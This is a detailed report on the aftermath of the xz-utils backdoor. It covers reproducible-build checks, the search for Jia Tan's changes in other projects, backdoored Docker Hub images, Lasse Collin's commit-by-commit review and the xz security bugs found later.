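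The administrators of cfarm, a group of machines that free-software developers share for testing, found the compromised package on only one of them. *CVE-2024-3094 (compromised xz-utils / liblzma)* (Jonglez, 2024) reports that they updated and rebooted that machine at 17:23 UTC on 29 March, about an hour and a half after Freund's message. It had been exposed since 18 March. They found no trace of an intrusion and thought one unlikely, partly because the machine accepted SSH connections on a non-standard port. They did not wipe it, but they told everyone who had logged in that the server had been running malicious code. Users needed that warning to judge the risk to their own accounts, because the payload was still poorly understood.

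### Rebuilding packages to see whether they had changed

Debian had a way to test its build servers directly. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets a program that matches bit for bit. If a compromised server had altered a package, a rebuild on a clean machine should produce a different result. Volunteers had worked for years to make Debian's packages reproducible, and Philipp Kern asked whether they could now use rebuilds to check recent security updates.

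Less than eleven hours after Freund's public message, Cascadian (2024) reported the results of rebuilding twelve packages in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*. Eleven were updates for the stable release, including the file server Samba and the web proxy Squid, and the other was the reverted xz-utils package from unstable. All twelve rebuilt packages were identical to the versions in Debian's archive.

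This is the best evidence from the first days that no one had used the build servers to tamper with packages. The check takes much less work than replacing 7,207 packages, and it tests whether tampering occurred. Cascadian was careful to state the check's limits. It covered Debian 12 but not the older Debian 11, and one package, openvswitch, was still building. Cascadian had not yet tried Chromium, Firefox or Thunderbird because they take so much time and disk space, though they would have been attractive places to hide malicious code.

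The machine used for checking might also have run the vulnerable xz, because Cascadian had used it to build packages from unstable over the previous couple of months. Two compromised machines could in principle make the same alteration and produce matching files. For the stable updates, malicious code would have had to escape from one build environment and then tamper with later builds in exactly the same way on both machines, which is far-fetched.

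The match for xz-utils is weaker evidence. Building xz-utils requires some packages that bring in xz-utils, so a copy must already be present. To get an identical result, Cascadian needed to recreate the original build environment, and the copy in it may have been the backdoored 5.6.0. That version could therefore have been present during both the official build of its replacement and Cascadian's rebuild, and if it had interfered, it might well have done so both times. A stricter test would have built the same source with a version of xz from before the backdoor installed, and compared the contents.

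Cascadian needed some trial and error to find the right snapshot of Debian's archive for that rebuild. Granting the open request to withdraw compromised packages from the snapshot archive would protect people who might install them by mistake, but it would also make it impossible to repeat any build that used them. It would make more sense to keep the packages available to investigators but inaccessible to ordinary installations.

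In the same thread, Bonaccorso (2024) asked for the same check on an update to util-linux, a collection of basic system commands, whose release Debian had postponed. The upload at first contained the finished packages but not their source, so there was nothing to check them against. Cascadian asked for the signed source, to be sure of testing the same code, and Bonaccorso added it.

None of this could have caught the original attack, because anyone who rebuilt xz 5.6.1 from Tan's tarball in a Debian build environment would also have got the backdoor. A reproducible build can show that a binary comes from a particular source, but someone still has to judge whether that source can be trusted.

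### Tan's work in other projects

The search for Tan's other work began within hours. The first find was in libarchive, a library that reads and creates tar, zip and other archive files. In the discussion after Freund's report, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy described an odd change that Tan had proposed and the project had accepted. Tan had replaced calls to a function named safe_fprintf with the ordinary fprintf where libarchive's tar program reported an error.

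Both functions print text, but the safe version first filters out control characters. A terminal treats some of those characters as commands to move the cursor, change colours or erase text already on the screen. Without the filter, a specially made archive might be able to put such commands into an error message and hide part of the output from the user. Ormandy thought the change "pretty minor" but a bit suspicious, coming from someone known to disguise backdoors.

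Ed Maste, a FreeBSD developer, wrote a fix about six hours after Freund's message. It added three lines and deleted two, restoring the safe function and correcting how the program looked up the reason for an error. The fix reached Debian's unstable branch on 30 March, according to Debian's package changelog, and FreeBSD's version 13 branch on 7 April (Maste, 2024, *tar*). Debian's stable release did not get it until 2 June, along with several fixes for reading RAR archives (Debian, 2024, stable changelog). Two months is slow, but the flaw was small and nobody had reported an attack that used it.

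*Xz backdoor / JiaT75 cleanup for libarchive* (Famulari) shows that the distribution Guix copied the fix in the same way, and how far Tan's small change had spread. Dozens of Guix packages depend on libarchive, including the VLC media player, the build tool CMake and two package managers. Diffoscope and reprotest, which people use to check whether builds are reproducible, also depend on it. Famulari tested the fix with one of the dependent packages, a graphical archive manager, and then released it. A more thorough test would have been better, but the change was simple enough that this was reasonable.

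One participant suggested that Guix also stop using libarchive's release tarballs and build from Git, which would remove a place to hide code. But Tan's change had been in the public commit history all along, and another participant replied that building from Git would not have helped. The change's only fault, they said, was that it did more than its message described.

Nobody established whether Tan meant the libarchive change to do harm. Release notes reproduced by DragonFly BSD list the fix under security and call the original a "possible vulnerability". The question did not need settling, because restoring the filter took almost no work and would have been a good idea even if Tan had made an honest mistake. Famulari reported that libarchive was going on to review all the code Tan had contributed.

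The Linux kernel was a different case because the changes were still waiting for acceptance. Collin had sent a series of patches for the kernel's own xz decompressor on 20 March, nine days before the disclosure, and Tan had helped write part of it. Ivan Delalande pointed out the series in a reply to Freund and hoped it would get extra scrutiny. Vegard Nossum, an engineer at Oracle, answered that it was probably safe. Nossum guessed that Tan's side had pushed it to get more people to upgrade to newer versions of xz, since it added support for some of the newer compression filters. Nossum still wanted people to look at it more closely, and copied the message to Andrew Morton, a senior kernel maintainer. A problem was easiest to catch at this stage, because a maintainer who has doubts about a pending patch can leave it out.

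Tan had also changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source programs by feeding them malformed input. According to Cox's timeline, Tan redirected the service's reports about xz to Tan's own address in March 2023. That July, Tan disabled ifuncs, the feature on which the backdoor later relied, in the builds that OSS-Fuzz tested, saying that they conflicted with an error-checking tool. Cox thinks this may have been innocuous in itself. It probably hid nothing, because a test build made from the Git repository would have lacked the file that started the backdoor. Both changes were made outside xz's own code, so someone who read only the commits to xz would have missed them. A full search has to include the outside services that a contributor could configure.

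All of these finds depended on knowing which name to look for. The only other obvious name was "Hans Jansen", the account behind the ifunc patches. Mastronardi (2026), in *Half a Second*, a book about the affair, observes that nobody has identified the person behind the attack. If the same people contributed elsewhere under names that nobody has connected with Tan, a search by author would miss those contributions.

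### Copies that stayed online

Some programs come with their own copy of xz, which replacing the system's library does not change. Python is one, because its standard library includes a module for xz files. On the day of the disclosure, a member of the project reported in *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor* that no Python release included a known malicious version. The newest version that Python had bundled was 5.2.5, which predates Tan's involvement. The project also kept its own copies of the outside source code needed for official releases, which helped when someone trying to build Python found that GitHub had locked the xz repository.

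The many packages that other people publish through PyPI, Python's public package index, were harder to check. The same announcement describes a search of their contents that found neither backdoored version. The author warned that the search relied on the names of compiled library files, so it could have missed a package that had renamed liblzma or built it into a larger file. Still, the negative result is believable because most publishers compile their packages on stable distributions, which never had the backdoored releases.

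The largest known group of leftover copies of the backdoor was found more than a year later on Docker Hub, a public library of container images. A container image holds a program and the parts of an operating system that it needs. Most people start from an existing base image, such as one of Debian's, and add their own software. The new image includes everything in the base image, including any backdoor.

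In August 2025 the security company Binarly found the xz backdoor in twelve Debian base images that anybody could still download. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) says the company had collected nearly 15 terabytes of images for another purpose and was using them to improve its detection of malicious code. Its software looked for the backdoor's unusual use of ifuncs, so it did not have to rely on version numbers. Ten of the images still had names, and all ten were dated 11 March 2024. The other two had no names, so people could fetch them only by cryptographic fingerprint.

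Binarly then looked for images that other people had built on these. Docker's interface cannot look up which images use a given base, and Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories, so the researchers listed by hand those that seemed likely to use Debian and wrote a script to check them. They found 24 more entries, which brought the total to 36. This is certainly an undercount, since they did not look for images built on those 24. They also covered only Debian, because its old images stay on Docker Hub, so the number of affected images based on Fedora or openSUSE is unknown.

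Several of the images they found were meant for building software. One was for the build server Jenkins, one ran automated jobs for GitHub, and six belonged to a series that provides common build tools. This kind of contamination had led Ubuntu to rebuild thousands of packages, although by 2025 researchers understood the payload much better and had reason to think that it attacked only sshd. Four of the 24 entries, including an image of security tools, were also the newest versions available in their repositories.

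At least one organisation was apparently using such an image. Binarly's Alex Matrosov told The Hacker News (2025) that the search began when the company detected malicious code at a customer and traced it to Docker Hub images. Binarly did not mention this in its own account. The company sells scanning software, so it has an interest in making the danger sound serious, but it published the fingerprint of every image, so others could check the finding.

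Binarly asked Debian to remove the base images. Haruyama (2025) first sent the request, *Docker Hub Debian image contains CVE-2024-3094 backdoor*, to Debian's cloud team, which closed it 14 minutes later because it does not maintain those images and referred the company to the people who do. The maintainers declined, telling Binarly that they had deliberately left the images up "as a historical curiosity" because an attack through them was extremely unlikely. It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* quotes Tianon Gravi, one of the maintainers, as explaining that the images were very old and came from Debian's development branches, so nobody should have used them for real work even when they were new.

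The argument about risk is fairly good, because an attacker would need the private key and network access to a container running an SSH server, which most containers do not run. Binarly only partly disagreed, and conceded that the practical danger was limited. The argument about age is weaker, because somebody who downloads the newest version of another publisher's image has no reason to suspect that it was built on a Debian build from March 2024. The maintainers could also have preserved the images as a historical curiosity by moving them to an archive with a warning, where researchers could still get them but automated systems would not fetch them by name. They appear to have given no public sign since then that they changed their minds.

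Docker Hub can remove images quickly when their publisher agrees. In March 2026, attackers placed malicious versions of the security scanner Trivy there, including one labelled "latest", which users get by default. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that Docker and Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, removed the malicious images on 23 March, four days after the first exposure. These images were a much more immediate danger than Debian's old ones because they could steal passwords and keys from anyone who ran them.

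Removing Debian's twelve images would have stopped people from building new images on them, but it would not have cleaned the 24 downstream images Binarly had already found. Those contain their own copies of the backdoored library, so each publisher would have to rebuild or withdraw its own.

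## The commit-by-commit review, April to May 2024

Lasse Collin, the remaining maintainer, started reviewing Tan's commits on the weekend of the disclosure. Writing as Larhzu, he said he put a first draft of his review online on 15 April 2024. He published the finished version on 29 May, the same day as clean releases of the software. The review notes, on the project's website, Tukaani, list the commits by month. Most get a single "OK", and some get a complaint or a long explanation.

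### What the review covered

The notes begin in December 2022, when Tan started merging commits without Collin. In *Beneath the Mask*, a study of GitHub contribution records, Nealon (2025) counted 24 change proposals that Tan merged with no review by anyone else. This was the most dangerous period. The notes don't cover the commits Tan wrote earlier in 2022, which Collin merged himself. Anyone who runs that code is relying on the checks Collin made at the time.

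Collin judged only the commits on the main branch, because their copies in the older release series were correct. He checked translations separately, because it is easier to compare a finished translation file with its source than to compare dozens of small updates.

Collin did not list trivial commits, such as corrected typos in comments or additions to the list of people to thank. This keeps the notes readable, but a malicious commit can have a harmless-looking message. One of the backdoor commits, which Collin caught and listed, had the message "Fix typos in crc32_fast.c and crc64_fast.c". Readers cannot tell which of the unlisted commits he opened and which he skipped because of their messages.

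He writes that he also never reviewed anything in the .github directory, which holds the instructions for tests that GitHub runs automatically. This omission is stranger, since Tan had looked after the automated tests.

### How he checked the larger changes

Some of Tan's commits touched hundreds of lines but supposedly changed nothing important. For two of these, Collin gives short chains of standard commands that anyone can run to check them.

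The first was a commit from July 2023 whose stated purpose was only to reorder existing lines. Git shows such a change as removed lines, each marked with a minus sign, and added lines, each marked with a plus. Collin's commands turn every minus into a plus, sort all the lines, and print only those that occur exactly once. If the commit only moved lines, every removed line has an identical added line, so the commands print only the file names.

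The other was a series from September 2023 that changed the style of quotation marks throughout the program and its documentation. Here the commands first make the same replacement in the removed lines, which should then match the added lines unless something else was changed.

These filters save a lot of reading, but an attacker who expected them could get past them. They ignore the order of lines, which matters in most code, and a harmful new line would disappear from the output if the commit added it twice. Collin offers the commands only as an aid. Anyone reusing them to audit a contributor who might know about them should still read the code.

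Translations come in two forms, a text file that people can read and a binary file that programs load. Collin compared the text files with the originals from the Translation Project, the volunteer group that supplies them, and found differences that he could explain, many of them spacing changes that kept columns aligned. He then regenerated the binary files from the text, and they were identical to those in the tarballs. For two of the releases, newer versions of the translation tools produce identical files only with a particular option, which he records. Regenerating the files was a good choice because Tan had hidden the backdoor in binary files that nobody could read.

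Tan had built and signed the tarballs for 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, which include the two most popular revert points, so Collin checked the tarballs separately. He found that the files in the repository matched those in the tarballs, apart from the translation files and a change log, which the packaging process updates. Each release had the same contents in every compression format, and no archive contained a second copy of a file, which would overwrite the first during unpacking. The PDF manuals were harder to check because they include a timestamp and vary with the software that makes them. Collin could say only that they looked normal and had normal sizes.

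Collin gives less detail about the build scripts that exist only in the tarballs, although Tan had put the backdoor's trigger there. He states that the tarballs contain nothing malicious, but 5.4.5 is the only one he describes comparing in full with a tarball of his own, and he did that before its release. He had noticed that the files in Tan's archive had the wrong owner and permissions. The simplest explanation was that Tan had used the standard packaging command instead of the project's own, but Tan would not admit it. Collin found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. When Debian and FreeBSD went back to 5.4.5 a few months later, they were using a tarball that had been checked more closely than most, though they probably did not know it.

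Collin also writes that he made and signed the 5.4.2 tarball himself and that Tan signed only the Git tag. This corrects *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, which treats 5.4.2 as the first release Tan built. Gentoo's choice of 5.4.2 as a revert point was therefore better than it first appeared.

### What he found

Collin judged most of Tan's work to be sound. Some of it was clumsy, and he had already fixed much of that during the two years they worked together. One of Tan's tests leaked memory. A copying mistake in April 2023 broke the code that recognises the Clang compiler. In January 2023, a change to how xz handles file name endings introduced a bug that remained until November, and the first fix was also wrong.

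The July 2023 memory calculation for a set of new command-line options was probably the worst of the work that appeared to be done in good faith. It worked as intended, but Collin found it hard to read and rewrote much of it in May 2024. The commit log of XZ Utils (2024) contains six later commits marked as corrections to the July 2023 commit, though none of the faults looked like an attack.

Collin admits that he twice gave in to Tan's insistence, first by letting some tests use the library's internal files and later by accepting additions to its public interface that he considered useless. He still sees nothing technically wrong with the additions.

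He identified eight commits as part of the backdoor:

| Month in 2024 | Commit message (shortened) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January | Add two RISC-V Filter test files | First preparation |
| January | Use smaller dictionary size in RISC-V test files | Altered those files again |
| February | Add a few test files | Added the hidden code |
| March | Fix false Valgrind error report with GCC | Gave a false explanation for the errors |
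| March | Fix typos in crc32_fast.c and crc64_fast.c | Edited code that the backdoor relied on |
| March | Update RISC-V test files | Altered the January files again |
| March | Test --single-stream can decompress bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz | Gave one of the hidden-code files an apparent use |
| March | Update two test files | Replaced the hidden code with a repaired version |

The first row supports the January date that Przymus and Durieux give for the start of the backdoor. The RISC-V files contained genuine test data, but the data would have fitted into much smaller files, according to the message of the commit that removed them. For the second row, Collin recalls that he had mentioned the dictionary size himself, which gave Tan a good excuse to replace the files.

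Collin cleared several other commits that outsiders had suspected. One made Git ignore build-to-host.m4, the file that contained the trigger in the tarballs. Collin considers this correct because the normal build tools create a file of that name along with several others, and none of them belongs in the repository. Another commit shortened the instructions for reporting security problems. He had already asked Tan to simplify similar texts, and thought that people who report such bugs need less guidance.

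The commits most likely to alarm someone unfamiliar with the code were those from February 2024 that reorganised the decoder, the part that unpacks compressed data. Joey Hess had feared a second backdoor there. The new version has a fast loop that checks once per round whether at least 21 bytes of input remain. A round can contain 48 steps that may each read a byte, so the loop looks as if it could read past the end of the data. Collin explains that a step reads a byte only under a condition that cannot hold at every step, and reports that both mathematics and experiments confirm the 21-byte limit. Similar code has been in the Linux kernel since 2010.

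Tan's original limit was 20 bytes. Collin raised it to 21 before merging the change, because the fast loop could make one more read after the end of the data. He later moved that read elsewhere and returned the limit to 20. An attacker who wanted to plant a vulnerability might well choose an error of this kind, but programmers also often make it by accident. Collin does not try to decide which it was, and he did not need to, because he had corrected the error before any release.

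He also defends a setting that stops AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches reads outside the permitted memory, from checking some of the checksum code. He calls the setting "obviously scary". The code reads 16 bytes at a time and can read up to 15 bytes beyond either end of the data, but it ignores the extra bytes and cannot crash the program by reading them. Collin had introduced the setting himself, and Tan only applied it in more places.

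### The full stop in the sandbox check

One act of sabotage is missing from the list of eight because Collin repaired the commit instead of reverting it. The commit affected Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up access to files and other resources it does not need, which limits what an attacker who takes over the program can do.

On 26 February 2024 Tan changed the build's check for Landlock. The old check only looked for a particular file, while the new one tried to compile a short C program that referred to the necessary system functions. This method was better because some systems have the file but lack the functions. However, one line of the program contained only a full stop, which is not valid C. The program therefore failed to compile on every machine, so the build treated Landlock as unavailable and left the sandbox out.

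Bantaloukas, an engineer at Arm, explained that such a small change was enough because a build runs many tests like this to find out what a system supports, and a test program that fails to compile is an acceptable result. Nobody would see an error unless they had explicitly required the sandbox.

The full stop did little damage because it was only in 5.6.1 and affected only people who built xz with CMake, an alternative to the project's usual build system. A participant in the mailing list thread Freund started, whose address begins with "sjw", knew of no distribution that did so.

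That participant credited commenters on GitHub with finding the full stop. Their remarks had just become inaccessible because GitHub had disabled the repository. About nine hours later, Collin (2024, *CMake*) replaced the full stop with an empty line. Loganaden Velvindron then reported in Freund's thread that git blame, a command that shows who last changed each line, traced the full stop to Tan.

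Strangers thus found within a day something that Collin had not noticed in a month. By the time he wrote the review, he was looking for similar problems. He notes that one commit from November 2023 "really is just space change, no dots", and that a later change to the sandbox code has no suspicious misspellings.

### Removing the backdoor without rewriting history

On 9 April, Collin removed the malicious files by adding a new commit that undid the eight earlier ones, instead of rewriting the repository's history to erase them. In the commit message, he gave several reasons for removing the backdoor, including that it slowed down machines, which led to "overwhelmingly negative user feedback", and that backdoors are bad for security.

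Lasse Collin, writing as Larhzu, explains that the main benefit of rewriting the Git history would have been to stop antivirus programs from complaining about the old files, which are harmless without the trigger. He does not say why the project decided against it, but one good reason is that rewriting would have made reports about the backdoor harder to check. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and the history before it, so removing a commit from January would have changed the identifiers of all later commits. Many people were then trying to check reports that cited commits by those identifiers.

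He also removed all support for ifuncs, the feature the backdoor had used to get control early. Tukaani's release notes, *XZ Utils 5.6.2 (stable)* (2024), state that this was "*NOT*" for security reasons. Ifuncs made xz only slightly faster, and only for programs that called the checksum functions directly. The extra code had also caused trouble with some compilers and one of the C libraries used on Linux.

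This explanation is believable, but removing the ifunc code also helped the review. Collin did not have to decide whether the patches from "Hans Jansen" were part of the plot, or look for further tricks in the code. He marked those commits as no longer relevant. When a distrusted contributor's work brings little benefit, deleting it can take less effort than checking whether it is safe.

The clean releases of 29 May were 5.2.13, 5.4.7 and 5.6.2, one for each series. Some people had wanted to abandon the 5.6 numbers and go straight to 5.8.0, but Collin thought that a 5.6.2 would make the clean-up clearer. Linux From Scratch, a project that teaches people to build their own Linux system, had put off its update until he finished the audit. According to its tracker, it had expected 5.8.0 and switched its plans to 5.6.2. Sebastian Andrzej Siewior imported 5.6.2 into Debian and took over the package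 at the same time (Debian's changelog). The new releases had a fault that prevented the shared library from building on some less common systems, such as those with mips64 processors, and Collin published a patch.

Several changes in 5.6.2 made it harder to repeat the attack. People who build xz with CMake can now delete the tests folder first to ensure that nothing in it affects the result. Collin added a program that generates the data for one of the binary test files, and removed two test files from 2009 that were hard to reproduce, although Tan had nothing to do with them. The release also dropped the PDF manuals and some other generated documents, in part because a tarball with fewer generated files is easier to compare with the repository.

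### Misleading names and times

A Git commit records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the repository, with a date for each. Outsiders following Tan's work often confused the two dates, partly because GitHub does not show them separately. Nealon found that Tan wrote a first commit in January 2022 but that its commit date is in July. In Cox's timeline, Collin merged a first commit by Tan in February. Nealon also dated Tan's first unreviewed merge to December 2022; an early account had put it in January 2023.

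The names on commits are unreliable too. In March 2023 Tan recorded a commit under Collin's name, by agreement, because Collin had done much of the work. Collin edited the big decoder changes and then committed them under Tan's name. A commit by Tan added the file that handles RISC-V programs, although Collin had written almost all of it. Tan also combined several of Collin's edits into one commit and rewrote the message.

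Hess's worry about commits under another person's name was therefore reasonable, although Collin says he had agreed to the one under his. He is probably right, since he would be the first to notice a commit under his name that he did not recognise. But a search for commits with Tan as author would have missed some of Tan's work and included some of Collin's. Reading every commit from the period, whatever name was on it, avoids this problem.

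The time zones caused more confusion. Most of Tan's commits carry the offset for China and neighbouring countries, eight hours ahead of Greenwich. A few have an offset of two or three hours, which fits eastern Europe and Finland, where Collin lives. On the mailing list, Alejandro Colomar suspected that Tan made these commits on days spent travelling to an intelligence agency for special work. Hess (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, replied that many of these commits had Collin as committer and looked like sets of patches he applied.

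Two days later, Colomar (2024) withdrew part of the analysis in the same thread, after checking the times with a script by Jacob Bachmeyer. The recent commits with a two-hour offset were Collin's. Tan had copied them to another branch with an option that makes the commit date the same as the author date. In one case, Collin wrote a small correction at 23:21 on 5 March and committed it two minutes later, but Tan's copy gives 23:21 for both times. Colomar now concluded that all of Tan's work was in the eight-hour zone. Bachmeyer (2024) said that this false lead had already received quite a bit of press.

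Collin's notes give similar, mundane explanations. Even so, people have kept looking for clues in the commit times. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* argues that the malicious commits came at unusual hours, which might mean that more than one person was inserting code. This is weak evidence, because the time comes from the contributor's own computer, and anyone can change their computer's clock.

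### Whether Collin was the right reviewer

At first, some people did not trust Collin either. On the day of the disclosure, Kees Cook wrote in the kernel mailing list thread about Collin's pending patches that Linux should accept no code from Tan, Collin or anyone else connected with the project's website until people fully understood the backdoor. This precaution was sensible because nobody could yet rule out that Collin was involved or that someone had taken over his accounts.

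A more lasting objection to Collin's review is that Tan had deceived him for over two years. Collin had already seen much of the code and approved some of it, whereas a bank auditor would not normally review accounts they had signed off themselves. Collin had also given in to Tan's persistence at least twice, and he had an understandable interest in finding his project mostly sound.

On the other hand, it is hard to see who else could have done the work in two months. The strongest support for this comes from Otto Kekäläinen, a Debian developer who re-examined Debian's xz package in autumn 2025. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, published on Optimized by Otto, he concludes that a diligent packager with good tools could not have spotted the attack. The commit that added the malicious test files had no explanation, accompanying test, or review, but plenty of honest commits are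 just as sloppy. He thinks only another xz developer could have seen that it fell below the project's usual standard.

Kekäläinen's method resembles Collin's work on the tarballs. He downloaded every version of the Debian package since 5.2.4, verified the signatures, checked the latest version's checksums against the original download, and then compared its tarball with Git. The tarball of 5.8.1 includes a generated script of more than 26,000 lines that is not in the repository, and thousands of lines of helper files. He thinks the only clue an expert might have noticed in the backdoored version was the version number of build-to-host.m4, which Tan had set to 30 when the genuine file was at 3. Comparing a tarball with the repository is therefore necessary but far from sufficient, because someone still has to regenerate or read the files that differ.

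Kekäläinen's post supports Collin's approach but doesn't confirm Collin's verdicts, because Kekäläinen was studying how Debian imports software and did not re-read Tan's two years of commits. He ends by asking people to do more audits and publish them.

Much of what Collin reports about the code is easy to recheck, because the code is public and he gives his reasons. But outsiders have only his word for how the commits came about. Tan had helped him off-list from early on, the two continued to discuss the work in private chats, and the notes often rely on those chats. Collin recalls that an error slipped in because his comment arrived slightly too late, that he had asked for a change, or that several people had discussed a question and the commit matched what they decided. A reader could not tell from the notes if Collin had forgotten a conversation or if Tan had steered one.

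A second person's review of the same commits would have helped with most of these problems, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest is a study by Przymus and Durieux, who went through 1,020 commits one by one to learn how the attacker used ordinary development practices. They did not try to certify that the code was safe. They confirmed that Tan never overwrote the repository's history, which agrees with what Collin had seen.

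Other people helped with parts of the code. The XZ Utils log includes thanks to someone called "xx" for pointing out typos and stray spaces, and it lists several faults that automated tools had found. Sam James, a Gentoo developer, contributed fixes and new automated tests before 5.6.2. James fits Przymus and Durieux's description of an unnamed long-time Gentoo contributor who became the second main maintainer after the attack.

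James also looked at some of the files that Collin had skipped. In a May 2024 commit that adds licence labels to the automated test instructions, James reports checking each one and finding it a straightforward use of GitHub's features. Kekäläinen's comparison shows that the .github directory is not in the 5.8.1 tarball, so a malicious change there could only have done harm on GitHub's servers. James was probably checking for copyright, though, since short, routine files raise fewer licensing questions. This check is the only sign that anyone went over those instructions after Tan left.

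## What later evidence says about the review, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, two and a half years after Collin finished his review, nobody had publicly reported a second backdoor by Tan. People have found other security bugs in xz since the review. If Tan wrote any of them, the review missed something, so the origin of each bug is worth checking.

| Bug | Fixed in | Fault | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
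| CVE-2024-47611 | 5.6.3, October 2024 | Odd characters in file names could change a command on Windows | Windows character conversion |
| CVE-2025-31115 | 5.8.1, April 2025 | Multithreaded decompressor freed memory too early | Collin |
| CVE-2026-34743 | 5.8.3, March 2026 | Overflow when a program adds to an empty index | Older than 5.0.0 |
| GHSA-5qpq-xqfv-j9pg | 5.8.4, September 2026 | Invalid write after memory runs out | Present since 5.0.0 |
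| xzgrep quoting (no number) | 5.8.4, September 2026 | Search options could run another program | Not stated |
| Three Debian entries | Probably 5.8.5, December 2026 | Not described | Not stated |

CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of security flaws, and GHSA numbers are GitHub's equivalent. Version 5.0.0 came out in 2010, eleven years before Tan's first patch.

### The bugs of 2024 and 2025

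No particular commit introduced the Windows bug, which affected the command-line tools but not the library. Older Windows programs use a limited character set, and Windows replaces any character outside it with one that looks similar. Some of the substitutes have a special meaning on a command line, so a maliciously named file could add an option or point to a different folder. XZ Utils (2026) credits two researchers at the security company DEVCORE with the discovery. The fix switches the tools to a character set that needs no substitutes, but it works only on a 2019 version of Windows 10 or later.

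CVE-2025-31115 is much closer to what Joey Hess had feared, because a damaged archive could make the decompressor write to memory it should not touch. The multithreaded decompressor gives each worker thread a buffer, which the main thread fills with compressed data. A worker that hit invalid data freed its buffer, even though the main thread might still be writing to it. Sebastian Andrzej Siewior, who now looks after xz in Debian, wrote the first version of this code, and Collin changed it heavily before committing it. Collin (2025) writes in the message with the fix, *Fix CVE-2025-31115 in XZ Utils 5.3.3alpha to 5.8.0*, that the bug "was indeed introduced by my changes" and was not in Siewior's version.

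People rarely invent admissions like this, and Siewior, who knew what the original contained, reviewed the fix. The message also identifies the faulty commit, so anyone can check. On the same day, Sam James told the security mailing list that Tan had not introduced the bug.

The review covered only Tan's commits, so this bug, which came from one of Collin's, does not count against it. The bug does suggest that the other scrutiny was of limited value. It was in every release from 5.3.3alpha to 5.8.0, so it was there in the spring of 2024, when many outsiders were reading liblzma and looking for this kind of fault. They missed it, and Harri Koskinen found it a year later.

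Automated testing also missed the bug, because Google's OSS-Fuzz service had no test program for the multithreaded decompressor. James adds that a new test program would probably have used an existing helper function, which passed in data in a way that could never trigger the bug. Collin has since improved the fuzzer, and with some changes it can detect the bug. Tan had once altered xz's settings on OSS-Fuzz, but a missing test program is an ordinary gap, and James reports nothing to suggest tampering.

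### An old bug beside an approved change

CVE-2026-34743 is the hardest of the known bugs to reconcile with a careful review. An .xz file contains an index, a list of records describing the blocks of compressed data. When liblzma reads an index, it first stores the number of records to expect so that it can allocate memory for them all at once. Adding the first record normally resets that number, but an empty index has no records to add, so the number stayed at zero. If a program then added a record to the index, liblzma allocated space for zero records and wrote the new one past the end of the allocated memory.

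The overflow posed little practical danger. James and Collin (2026), in *XZ Utils 5.8.3 and a security fix*, explain that programs rarely use these functions directly and have little reason to add to an index they have just read, so probably no real program could trigger it. OSV's *CVE-2026-34743* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates its severity 1.7 out of 10. The security company Cantina found the overflow with Apex, an agent it uses to test software.

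Tan did not write the bug. Collin (2026), in *liblzma*, dates it to before 5.0.0. OSV lists affected versions back to 4.42.2alpha, but this adds little evidence because its entry gives the commit that introduced the bug as unknown and therefore counts every earlier version as affected.

However, the overflow happens in lzma_index_append, a function Tan had changed. Collin had read and approved that change during the review, so he had a reason to look closely at the function while looking for sabotage. He did not see the memory error, which had been there for more than thirteen years.

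It would be unfair to make too much of this, because the function's assumption that it receives a number greater than zero looks reasonable. The zero comes from a different function, lzma_index_prealloc, and only when a third piece of code has read an empty index. Collin was also judging Tan's change, and nothing found since suggests that the change was bad. The repair replaces a zero with the normal default and adds a check to lzma_index_append. The project also added a test case, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-34743*.

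Still, a saboteur could exploit the same weakness. Suppose Tan had noticed the stray zero and made a small, sensible change somewhere else that caused programs to add records to an empty index. A reviewer reading that commit would have found nothing wrong, because the dangerous line was old and written by someone else. Commit-by-commit review is poor at finding this kind of sabotage, even when reviewers check that each change does what its message describes.

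### The bugs without an author

The releases of late 2026 are harder to trace. Version 5.8.4, of 9 September, has 16 corrections to the library, the xz command and its helper scripts. The main one fixes a fault that could at least cause a crash when a program runs out of memory while setting up a decoder and then reuses the decoder for another file. Richard Purdie quotes the release notes in an update for the Yocto Project, which builds Linux for embedded devices. They include a line, missing from the announcement, that the fault affects every version since 5.0.0, so it began there. But the fault appears in four decoders, and at least one of them, for the lzip format, is newer than 5.0.0, so somebody must have repeated the mistake later.

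Collin does not give the origin of most of the other faults he corrected, but he does mark which older branches received each repair, and this helps a little. Two faults date from version 5.7.1alpha, released in January 2025, so Tan cannot have written them. One of these was a use-after-free, in which the program kept using memory it had already released. Collin also repaired 11 of the 16 in the 5.2 branch, at least in part.

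Those 11 faults do not necessarily predate Tan's commits, because the maintainers had copied his commits into the 5.2 branch from version 5.2.6 onwards. A better test would be to check whether each fault also exists in 5.2.5, the last version with no commits by Tan. The source code of 5.2.5 is public, so the test would not take long, but nobody appears to have published one.

The first fault to check should be the one in the xzgrep search script. The script mishandled a quotation mark at the end of an option, so anyone who could choose the search options could make it run another program. Collin's example runs a harmless command that prints the user's identity. The fault would matter on, say, a website that passes visitors' searches to xzgrep. Collin lists the repair among the ordinary bug fixes, without a vulnerability number, and does not say who wrote the faulty line.

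Tan is probably not the author. Debian's *Information on source package xz-utils* lists earlier security flaws, from 2015 and 2022, in xzgrep or the script it is based on, so such scripts had flaws long before Tan could have had much to do with them. A related repair gave xzdiff, which compares compressed files, a precaution that xzgrep had gained in August 2022. Someone had forgotten to make the same change in both.

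The three newest security issues in xz have no public explanation. Debian listed them as open on 4 December 2026, under temporary numbers and without descriptions, the day after version 5.8.5 entered its unstable branch. They applied to three Debian releases, which contain xz 5.4.1, 5.8.1 and 5.8.4. Debian did not list its unstable branch as affected, so 5.8.5 probably fixes them.

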